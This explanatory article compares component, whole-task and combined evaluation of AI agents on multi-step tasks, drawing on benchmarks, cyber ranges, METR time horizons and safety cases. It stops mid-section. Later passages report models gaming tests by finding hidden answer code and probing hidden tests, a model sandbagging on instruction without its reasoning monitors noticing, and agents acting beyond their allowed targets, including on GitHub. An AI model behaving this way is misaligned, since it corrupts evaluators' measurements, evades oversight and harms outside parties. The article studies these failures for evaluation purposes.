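# Whether Multi-Step AI Tasks Should Be Evaluated as Separate Specialised Components

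## What it means to split a task, a system or a test into parts

A multi-step task requires several actions, with later actions using the results of earlier ones. To fix a bug in a large program, for example, someone has to find the faulty code, change it, and check that the change broke nothing else. AI systems now do a good deal of this work, and the people who test them have to decide what to test. They can score each step separately, score only the final result of the whole task, or test a set of models and tools together, because the set may be able to do something that none of its parts can do alone. These choices can lead to different conclusions about the same AI system, sometimes including whether it can do the task at all.

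### The basic terms

A language model is a program that takes in text, and in many recent cases images, and produces text in reply. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop in which the model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model continues from there. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, describes one turn of this loop as a series of steps. The agent observes its surroundings, retrieves relevant information from its memory, proposes an action, has the proposal checked, and then executes it, which changes both the surroundings and the memory before the next turn. Most actions go through tools, which are programs the model can call to do things such as search the web, query a database or run code.

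The scaffold is the software around the model that prompts it, connects the tools and manages the memory. Many writers call this the "harness", but usage is unsettled, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) tries to clarify the two terms. Nobody can test an agent without some scaffold, so a score always reflects the model and the scaffold together, as *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, states explicitly. The guide also distinguishes the transcript, the complete record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the world at the end. For example, an agent may say in the transcript that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

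Models read and write text in tokens, short pieces that are often less than a word. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. This differs from the token budget, which is the amount of text a system may read or generate during a task. The evaluator usually sets the token budget, which serves as a rough measure of computation.

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to draw out a model's best performance, for instance by rewording the instructions until the model stops misreading them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union. It warns that an evaluator who does too little elicitation misses abilities that the default settings hide, while one who does the wrong kind fits the set-up so closely to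 the test that the score no longer reflects what the model can do elsewhere.

Systems can also be classified by their number of agents. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) represents a system as a graph whose nodes are language-model agents and tools, and whose arrows are the messages between them. A single-agent system has exactly one language-model node, and a multi-agent system has more than one. One model with forty tools is therefore still a single-agent system, even if it rereads and corrects its own work.

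### Three things that people call decomposition

An evaluator can split a task into steps and score them. A builder can split a system by giving different steps to different models, agents or tools. Anyone can use results on the parts to argue for a claim about the whole. These three practices often occur together, which makes it easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another, but each can occur without the other two.

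A system can be split into parts and still be scored as a whole. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) describes a program-writing system that divides the work among five agents with the job titles of a software company, from product manager to quality-assurance engineer. The researchers tested it on two standard collections of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, and scored only the final code, not the product manager's plan or the architect's design. The system solved 85.9% of HumanEval and 87.7% of MBPP with a single attempt at each problem.

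The reverse arrangement, one system with several scores, appears in a worked example in Anthropic's guide. A single coding agent has to repair a login page that lets people in with an empty password. The agent does the whole task itself, but several graders score the attempt. One runs tests on the repaired page, another checks the security log for the blocked login, and a third checks that the agent read the relevant files, edited one of them and ran the tests.

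A reader can split a conclusion, by inferring that a model can do a whole task from its scores on the parts, even when no evaluator has split the task and no builder has split the system. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page of the company's most capable public model for technical work, lists 82.1% on a test of web search, 73.4% on a test of reading charts and 69.9% on a test of software engineering. A reader might infer, though Anthropic does not, that a model with those scores must be able to reproduce a published data analysis, since such work consists of searching, reading charts and writing code.

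### One data analysis, tested three ways

In an invented example, a published study found that towns which kept their libraries open later lent 12% more books. The task is to reproduce that figure from public records, and it has five steps: find the data, clean them, run the analysis, check it, and write it up. Some features of the records could cause mistakes. The library authority has released them twice, and the study used the corrected release. A few towns also merged during the period and appear under two names.

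An evaluator who favours component evaluation writes a separate test for each step. She supplies the corrected records for the cleaning test, regardless of what the model found in the search test, and an expert-cleaned file for the analysis test. A mistake in one step therefore cannot lower the score on the next, and her five scores show which steps the model does poorly. But she has not watched the model work from its own earlier output, so she can only infer how well it would do the whole reproduction.

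She could also let the model run from start to finish and check whether it reaches milestones set in advance, such as having the corrected release or having merged the double entries. Like scoring steps, counting milestones gives a number of parts done out of five, but now the model's mistakes carry over into later steps. If it downloads the uncorrected release, every later step starts from the wrong numbers.

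In whole-task evaluation, the evaluator first blacks out the 12% in the study so that the system can't copy it. The evaluator then gives one system the study, a computer with internet access and a token budget, and scores the final figure and the report. A success shows directly that the system can do this task under these conditions. A failure is harder to use, because the score is the same whether the system never found the data or made a mistake in the last table. Reading the transcript may show which happened.

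Combination evaluation tests a set of components together: a search tool for data archives, a model trained to clean tables, a statistics package, an agent instructed to look for errors, and a model that writes well. The evaluator scores what the set produces and can remove one component at a time to find out what each adds. If the set reproduces the figure and a single general model does not, the capability exists, and a test of the single model would have missed it. The set may have succeeded because the specialists are better at their steps, or only because five components read and wrote far more text than one model did.

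### Why the systems of 2023 came in parts

Separate components seemed necessary when the first agents appeared. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) gave three reasons. Language models of the time could handle only text, not images or speech. Many real requests consisted of several subtasks, which required coordinating several models. And on some hard tasks, a general language model was still weaker than a model trained for that task alone.

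Shen and colleagues made ChatGPT the controller of a large stock of specialised models, which the company Hugging Face hosts for public use. The controller turned a request into a list of tasks, noted which depended on which, chose a model for each from written descriptions, and composed a reply from the results. One user asked for the pose of a person in a picture, a new picture in that pose, and a spoken description. The controller planned six tasks, from pose detection to speech synthesis. The full list of models was too long for the controller's context window, so the system gave it only the most downloaded models of the right type. Some language models could by then take in 32,000 tokens, but Shen and colleagues considered even that too few for connecting numerous models.

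Shen and colleagues also had people grade each stage and the final result on 130 requests. With GPT-3.5 as controller, 91% of the plans and 94% of the model choices passed, yet the system resolved only 63% of the requests. If the two stages failed independently and nothing else could go wrong, the expected figure would be about 86%. The graders also judged whether the plans and choices were rational, and on this measure the stages scored 78% and 84%. Multiplying those scores gives 66%, close to the actual 63%. Someone with only the stage scores would have had to choose between two forecasts 20 points apart.

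In *ChatDev*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to writing software. They wrote that turning written requirements into working software in a single step was still a significant challenge, so they divided the job into design, coding and testing, and split the last two into smaller subtasks. In each subtask, two agents talked until they agreed on a solution, with one instructing and the other answering. The context window could not hold everything the agents had written, so the agents kept their full dialogue only within a phase and passed only the finished solutions to the next phase.

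Hong and colleagues built MetaGPT to address a different problem. They had found that when builders naively chain language models together, each model builds on whatever the previous one made up. To prevent this, they borrowed standard operating procedures from human firms. Their agents exchanged structured documents instead of chatting, and each agent read only the documents relevant to its role. The engineer agent also ran its own code and debugged it up to three times.

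A "specialised component" can be either a separately trained model or a role assigned to a language model. HuggingGPT's specialists were separately trained models. The two agents in a ChatDev conversation, as Qian and colleagues describe them, are one language model under two sets of instructions, and a MetaGPT role consists of a profile, a goal, some constraints and a few tools. Evidence that trained specialists help is therefore weak evidence that assigning roles helps. A system with specialists is also not necessarily a multi-agent system. HuggingGPT has a single language model in charge, which uses the other models much as an agent uses tools, while ChatDev is clearly a multi-agent system even if the same model plays every role.

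Splitting a system can also lose information between the parts and slow the system down. *Hello GPT‑4o* (OpenAI, 2024) describes ChatGPT's earlier voice function as a pipeline of three models. One transcribed speech, a language model answered in text, and a third read the answer aloud. The language model never received the speaker's tone or the background noise, because the transcript did not contain them. When the language model was GPT-4, users waited 5.4 seconds on average for a reply. OpenAI replaced the pipeline with one model trained on text, images and sound together, and the average wait fell to about a third of a second.

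### What remains of those limits in 2026

Memory has grown the most. *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's specification of a model from September 2026, gives a context window of one million tokens, about thirty times the size Shen and colleagues found too small. Models also need less help from the software around them. Earlier Claude models struggled with the game Pokémon FireRed even with extra tools from a scaffold, but Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had finished it from screenshots alone. Gao and colleagues had already observed in 2025 that better long-context reasoning, memory and tool use were easing many of the limits that first led people to build teams of agents.

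Anthropic concluded from rebuilding a scaffold for long programming jobs that every component reflects an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. The scaffold had made the model build one feature at a time. When Claude Opus 4.6 arrived, the company removed that division and let the model work continuously. It kept two separate agents. One planned the product, because without it the model built less ambitious programs. The other tested the result, which was still worth its cost on work at the edge of the model's ability.

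Some of the old limits remain. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the model's entry in Amazon's cloud documentation, lists text and images as inputs, but not audio, speech or video, and lists only text as output. The HuggingGPT user who wanted a spoken description would still need a second model. Builders also split systems for reasons other than a model's inability to do a task. OpenAI's voice model GPT-Live handles the conversation itself but can consult a separate, stronger model when a question needs deeper reasoning or a tool, so that the conversation does not stall. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents on one job. When a model can assemble its own team, using a single capable model and using a large team are no longer clearly separate options.

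### The views and the questions between them

There are three competing views on how to measure capability on multi-step tasks. The first is that evaluators should test the steps separately and use the step scores to draw conclusions about the whole task. In related guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check whether what they are measuring has sub-components and to keep these from confounding one another, although the guidance does not cover tests of agents on long tasks. The second view is that evaluators should give one general system the entire task and score the final result. The third is that they should test models and specialised tools as a set. Supporters of the second and third views can both accept Xu's advice to treat an agent as a system rather than a model, because their disagreement is about which system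 to test.

Much of the disagreement is factual. If scores on individual steps predict success on the whole task, there is little reason to pay for long, expensive runs. Otherwise, step scores can overstate or understate how well a system would do on the whole task. If one model can now fill the roles that ChatDev and MetaGPT gave to several agents, testing that model alone may miss very little. Where a team of agents still does better, it matters whether the gain comes from specialisation or from a larger token budget, because a single agent could be given the larger budget too. All of these comparisons depend on how much the evaluator's choice of hints, budget and scaffold affected the score.

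## The case for testing each step separately

### What a score of zero leaves out

On hard tasks, many whole-task scores are zero, and a zero doesn't show how close a system came. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten combinations of model and scaffold could reproduce a key experiment from each of 93 scientific papers, in fields from antenna design to computational biology. An attempt counted as a full reproduction if it earned more than 90% of the marks on an expert's list of requirements. On 71 of the 93 tasks, none of the ten systems achieved this. Recording only full reproductions would not have shown which systems were nearly there on those 71 tasks and which had barely started.

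The partial marks also separate systems that tie on full reproductions. Claude Opus 5, Kimi-K3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 each reproduced seven experiments in full, but their average marks ranged from 52.5% for Opus 5 to 40.8% for GLM-5.3. To locate where the work went wrong, Wu and colleagues sorted the requirements into building the scientific model, running it, and validating the result. The average marks across all systems were 62.7%, 61.8% and 42.9% respectively, so a developer who wants more full reproductions should probably start with validation. On one task, designing a component for an optical chip, GPT-6 Astra earned full marks for running the simulation but only 41.9% for validating the result.

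These marks all came from complete attempts, in which a bad model could still spoil the validation. Component evaluation removes that effect and lets the evaluator repeat a cheap test of one step many times without running the rest of the task. The approach comes naturally to people who already see the work as a series of separate jobs, as the security company AISLE sees the search for software flaws.

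### Partial credit in PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from a leading 2024 conference. The agent receives the paper and some clarifications from its authors. It has to write all the code from scratch, including one script that reruns the experiments. It may browse the web but not look at the authors' code. The evaluators then copy its work to a fresh machine and run the script there, so an agent gains nothing by typing in the published numbers.

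The rubric for grading each replication is a tree. The whole replication is at the top, the paper's main contributions are below it, and further levels divide these into smaller requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees end in 8,316 such items, each graded pass or fail. Every branch has a weight, and its score is the weighted average of the scores beneath it. If a paper has a main experiment with weight 3 and a side experiment with weight 1, an agent that earns 40% on the main one and 100% on the side one gets (3 × 40 + 1 × 100) / 4 = 55%.

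Some items check whether the results match the paper's, some whether the agent's script actually ran a given experiment, and some whether the code looks correct. In principle, the result items would be enough, since replication means matching the results. Starace and colleagues added the others so that scores would rise gradually as agents improve. They decided against grading code alone because in practice nobody can be sure that code is correct without running it. Items are weighted by importance, not difficulty, so an agent that scores 50% has not necessarily done half the work.

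In 2025 the best agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 averaged 13.2%, and four other models scored under 10%. People who had or were working towards PhDs in machine learning attempted three of the papers. Their best of three attempts per paper averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1 on the same papers. With pass-or-fail scoring, both the people and the models would very likely have scored at or near zero.

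The full test was expensive. One 12-hour attempt by o1 cost about $400, or $8,000 for the full set. Grading by hand took an expert tens of hours per attempt, so the team used a language model as the judge, at $66 per attempt. (Its agreement with human graders was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect.) They also released a cheaper version, Code-Dev, which skips running the experiments and grades only the code items. They expected it to halve the cost of the attempts, and it cut the cost of grading to about $10 per attempt. Code-Dev is close to a component evaluation in the strict sense, but it provides less information than the full test. o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev, and scores on the two versions correlated only weakly (0.48, where 1 would be perfect).

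In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team reported PaperBench scores of 93.0% for its Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. According to a note under the results, these are Code-Dev scores judged by a Claude model, so they can be compared with o1's 43.4% but not with the 21.0% from the full test. In about 16 months, the best agents went from writing less than half of the required code to writing nearly all of it. But these scores don't measure how often the code gives the right results when run. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, which do run the code, Qwen3.8-Max averaged 46.8% and fully reproduced five of 93 experiments. Those experiments come from other sciences and use unfamiliar software, so the steps that Code-Dev leaves out can explain only part of the gap.

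### Why one failed step can settle the matter

A low score on a single step sometimes supports a firm conclusion about the whole task. Suppose that every route to an outcome T passes through a step S. Each success at T then includes a success at S, so T cannot happen more often than S does:

P(T) ≤ P(S)

If a task requires several steps, it cannot be more likely to succeed than the least likely of them. An evaluator who has measured the success rate of one necessary step can therefore use it as an upper limit for the whole task, without testing the other steps or knowing how the steps affect each other.

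In the library study, a system has to reproduce a published figure from public records. Suppose a model finds the corrected records in 90 of 100 tests, merges the double entries for renamed towns in 2 of 100, runs the analysis properly in 95 and writes a sound report in 99. If the figure comes out wrong whenever the double entries stay in, the model's chance of reproducing it is about 2% at most, and better searching or writing would not raise that limit. The remaining step, checking the analysis, would be in every sensible plan but isn't strictly necessary, because a model that gets everything right the first time has no need to check. Failing the checking test therefore wouldn't rule out reproducing the figure.

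The ceiling has two practical limits. First, a small number of tests leaves it uncertain. A model that fails 20 times out of 20 could still have a success rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level, and lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. Second, the ceiling applies only to a single attempt. Someone who can make 100 independent attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, which matters a great deal if one success is enough to cause the damage.

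Passing every step proves much less than failing one. Suppose the four necessary steps are also sufficient, and the model gets each one right in 90% of its attempts at the whole task. Its success rate on the whole task then lies between 60%, if the failures never coincide, and 90%, if they all fall in the same attempts. Separate tests do not guarantee even 60%, because the evaluator supplies clean inputs. A model that fails with a clean file is unlikely to do better with its own messy one, so clean inputs make a failure more convincing and a pass less so.

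High scores on some steps can be weak evidence that the whole task will succeed. In Wu and colleagues' results, the system scored at least 80% on both building the model and running it in 304 attempts, but only 53 of those attempts (17%) ended in a full reproduction. The necessary-step argument gives only an upper limit on the chance of whole-task success, and estimating the chance itself from step scores requires further assumptions.

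### Ruling out a danger

When a task is dangerous, a developer wants a ceiling on what the system can do. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. For AI, the simplest kind of safety case is an inability argument. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the developer claims that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried, and supports this by showing that it stays below certain capability "red lines".

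*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out such an argument for cyberattacks. It starts from the claim that the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks this into risk models, each of which names an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. In the main example, a technically minded person without security training uses the AI system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer then picks proxy tasks, which stand in for the real activity in a test. Here they are two sets of security puzzles, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them. The developer also needs to know how people at different skill levels score on the puzzles. This part of the case holds if the AI system does not raise the untrained person to the level of a security apprentice.

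The necessary-step argument applies to the two sets of puzzles. Goemans and colleagues consider them adequate if failing *either* set is enough to dismiss the risk model. That makes sense because this attacker has to both find a flaw and exploit it to do the damage. They also advise developers to test the easiest risk models, reasoning that an AI model that cannot help with the simplest attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This inference is weaker, since it assumes that attacks that are hard for people are also hard for AI systems.

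OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses this argument to assess dangerous capabilities, which OpenAI ranks by level up to Critical. In biology, a model is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or can complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI hypothesises that designing a new pathogen is one of the bottlenecks, and it tests this step with four prediction tasks on harmless or indirect stand-ins. Astra scored below the threshold on all four, with 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 on one and 0.45 against 0.75 on another. OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology.

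The conclusion is reasonable, but weaker than the formula suggests. Astra sometimes succeeded at the step, but scored below thresholds that OpenAI calls preliminary and difficult to set, and that for the newer tasks it based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The necessary-step argument also needs an upper bound on what the model can do at that step, whereas OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound, because better prompting, longer runs or another scaffold might improve the results. The argument therefore holds only if the score is far enough below the threshold that such improvements would not close the gap, and on the closest of the four tasks the gap is small.

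To establish that a danger is present, OpenAI looked instead for complete attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed GPT-5.6 Sol below the Critical level for cybersecurity. Sol found flaws in well-protected software and built parts of attacks, but never a complete working one. It was held back mainly by its judgement about which leads to pursue and how to turn a crash into control of the program. Two months later OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level, partly on the evidence of attacks it had carried out from start to finish. Astra broke into a test build of a browser after 29 hours. When experts noticed that the build lacked some of the usual protections, Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours.

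### Where the argument can fail

The inference holds only if there is no way around S, and a test in the Astra card shows how easily an evaluator can miss one. OpenAI gave the model a description of a known flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine and asked for a working exploit. Astra failed to exploit that flaw, but it recalled a different one from memory and used it to take control of the program. An evaluator who had defined the step as "exploit this flaw" would have correctly recorded a failure, but wrongly concluded that Astra could not take control of the program. Similarly, in the library example, a model that cannot merge double entries can still succeed if someone has posted a clean copy of the records online.

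Defenders of component evaluation can reply that the evaluator should define a step by what it achieves, for example "gain control of the program by any means". This closes most of the side routes, but a broader definition makes the test more like a test of the whole task and saves the evaluator less work. No list of steps can cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Goemans and colleagues accept this and rely on other measures for such attacks. The developer watches for new kinds of attack after release, revises the safety case when one appears, and keeps a procedure for taking the model offline. They also acknowledge that the harm may come faster than the response, and that a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

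A person or a tool can also supply the missing step. A statistician could merge the library's double entries in an afternoon and return the file to the model, and the 2% ceiling would no longer apply. In biology, the nonprofit SecureBio, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, similarly found that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. These experts already have the hands-on skill and need the model only for the part they cannot do.

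Evaluators can answer this objection by testing the step with the help included. Goemans and colleagues recommend experiments in which people attempt the task with the AI system, as well as tests of agents equipped with tools. OpenAI ran a test with tools in one of its four biology tasks, where Astra could call on specialised biological models and still missed the threshold. Such tests cover only the helpers the evaluator thought to include. Experiments with people are also expensive, and paid volunteers may not try as hard as a real attacker would.

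The last weakness is elicitation, since a low score on S may reflect the test rather than the model's ability. Refusals alone can determine whether a score falls above or below a threshold. On a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the threshold of 80%. But it had refused to answer many questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI uses this correction to get a cautious upper estimate. For the most sensitive topics, it also tests a version of the model that it has not trained to refuse. Goemans and colleagues go further and ask for repeated rounds of better prompts, tools and further training on the task, until the evaluators know of nothing else that would predictably help much. They would also set thresholds low enough that a moderate improvement after release would not make the model dangerous.

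A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform without being noticed, and the monitors that read its reasoning did not detect it doing so. This makes out of date the 2024 judgement by Goemans and colleagues that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. There is no sign that Astra does this unprompted in capability tests, but evaluators can no longer assume that it can't. Goemans and colleagues say that further training on good examples of the task should expose most sandbagging, though it can fail if the examples are poorly suited to the model.

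Even a sound exclusion applies only to the system tested, with the tools available at the time. OpenAI's finding about Sol may have been correct, but it was of no use for Astra eight weeks later. A company that serves a model from its own computers can repeat the tests and withdraw the model if the results change. It cannot withdraw a model once it has published it for anyone to download, so Goemans and colleagues expect the safety case for such a model to need much more foresight about later threats.

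## The case for testing one general system on the whole task

A system can do well on a test of every step and still fail at the task. Supporters of whole-task evaluation therefore measure the result directly, because that is what people want from the system. For example, a researcher who needs to reproduce the library study wants the figure, and a clean table is of little use without it.

Supporters of whole-task testing also regard linking the steps as a skill of its own. During a long task, a system has to keep track of what it has done, notice and recover from mistakes, and decide what to do next. An evaluator who supplies fresh inputs for each step tests very little of this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that until about November 2025 many models stalled early in cybersecurity runs, and giving them more tokens mostly raised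 the cost. AISI attributed the stalling to models losing track of their situation, recovering badly from failures and being unable to plan far ahead.

METR, a research non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, uses a similar idea to decide what counts as a long task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Debugging a complex system for hours counts as a long task because each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what the earlier repairs were.

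A list of steps also reflects the evaluator's guess about how a system will do the task. The system may do it another way, as GPT-6 Astra did when it exploited a different browser flaw from the one OpenAI had given it.

### Single challenges and a simulated network

AISI gives models both kinds of test. Its narrow suite has 96 challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The easiest suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest require ten years or more in the field. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that the institute went on to build something larger because these challenges were too simple and unrealistic for advanced AI systems and represented the monitoring side of security poorly.

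The larger tests are cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers and services with planted weaknesses. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers in four sub-networks. An attack on it takes 32 steps in sequence, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. The agent starts with network access but no login details, and can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI records how many steps the agent completes as well as whether it finishes, so this is a whole-task evaluation with milestones.

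In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete runs. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all 10. The seven failed attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, just over halfway. Claude Opus 4.6 had the next-highest average, 16 steps, and never finished.

On the hardest single challenges, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The gap between 73% and 3 in 10 doesn't measure how much harder it is to link steps together, because the steps of the range are different tasks from the challenges. A better comparison is between models that tie on the challenges. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, tested two models that anyone can download. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on the narrow challenges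 at all four levels of difficulty. In the range, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, ending about as far along as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro tied with Opus 4.5 on the challenges but did worse in the range than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Claude model.

In both cases, one model got less far than another with the same measured skills when it had to use those skills in sequence. AISI limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per challenge, but the ties also held at 50 million, so the smaller budget probably doesn't explain the difference. AISI treats the range comparison as the weaker evidence because it has few ranges. A single step that happened to suit the Claude models could also have produced this pattern.

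### Range results during 2026

Before Mythos Preview, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared seven models in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed in "The Last Ones" rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at that limit.

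The best single run in that study completed 22 of the 32 steps. The researchers estimate that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack. If human time is a fair measure of work, the run covered 69% of the steps but only about 43% of the work. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps may likewise overstate how much of the work it completed.

AISI has published two estimates of how long the whole range would take a human. Folkerts and colleagues estimate 14 hours, while the institute's posts from April and July give 20 without explaining the higher figure. Any measure of a model's performance on this range in human hours is therefore uncertain by about 40%.

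In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. This is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better, since two equally capable models would often differ by that much over ten runs each. But the range had room to show a difference, while the narrow suite had little. In that suite, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest challenges on every attempt, even with the small budget, and GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six.

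Finishing the range proves less than the name "full network takeover" suggests, because AISI's networks have no active defenders, few of the usual protective tools, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it access. Defences still seem to matter for later models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), by the evaluator Irregular, found that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

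### METR's time horizon

AISI doesn't use the ranges to estimate a general trend, because there are only two. METR has a much larger set of whole tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and summarises a model's results as a single figure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

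To estimate a horizon, METR first needs a human time for each task. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, which has this form when task length is on a logarithmic scale:

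P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and the chance of success is one half. METR also uses the curve to find the task length at which the chance of success is 80%.

The values below come from METR's data file as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports it for October 2026. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

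| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
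| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The two figures for Mythos Preview imply that b is about 0.8. On that curve, the model would succeed at roughly 91% of one-hour tasks and 65% of eight-hour tasks. The choice of reliability level can also change which model looks better. Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. The estimates are too uncertain to be sure of either ranking.

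Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for two hours. A model's success rate also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

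The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its test set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-tested some older models. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance.

The task set mainly lacks long tasks. The enlarged set has 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on only five of them. According to Metavert, just five tasks in the set take 16 hours or longer. METR wrote in its February progress report that the set was already nearly saturated, and since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The figure for Mythos Preview is above that limit. When a model fails very few tasks, small choices in fitting the curve have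 larger effects. A correction to the fitting method in March cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR (2026), and brought Opus 4.6 down from about 14.5 hours to 12.

Longer tasks would help only for a while. In a review of alternative measures, METR points out that some comparisons with people stop being informative once an agent does better than a human at every level of spending. The review also describes a way to get more information from each task. The evaluator can ask how long a person would need to reach the agent's score, instead of passing or failing the agent. This still measures the final result but gives credit for partial success.

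METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. In follow-up research, METR found that agents did substantially worse when graders judged the work as a whole. An agent can therefore pass the final test without doing everything a user would expect of a finished job.

### Routes the evaluator did not want

A whole-task test lets the system choose its own method, but the evaluator still has to decide which methods are acceptable. METR faced this problem in June 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, Sol found hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

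METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting those attempts as successes raised it to more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR (2026) considers none of these a robust measurement. As of October, METR's data file had no horizon for any newer leading model.

The problem also occurs with models other than Sol and in evaluations by organisations other than METR. Metavert reports that when METR reviewed apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. In July, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Scoring only the final result is therefore not enough, and METR uses both software and human reviewers to look for cheating in the transcripts.

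An agent can also act outside the test environment. In an evaluation that began on 25 July, AISI told agents to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve one final flag. The instructions named the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits. AISI allowed internet access and ran the models without their usual cyber safeguards to see the most they could do. According to OpenAI, AISI identified 19 events, two involving Sol and the rest involving another company's models. Some of the agents' malicious activity took place on GitHub, a real site where programmers share code. A test of one isolated step would have given them much less opportunity to do this.

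### What an early failure leaves untested

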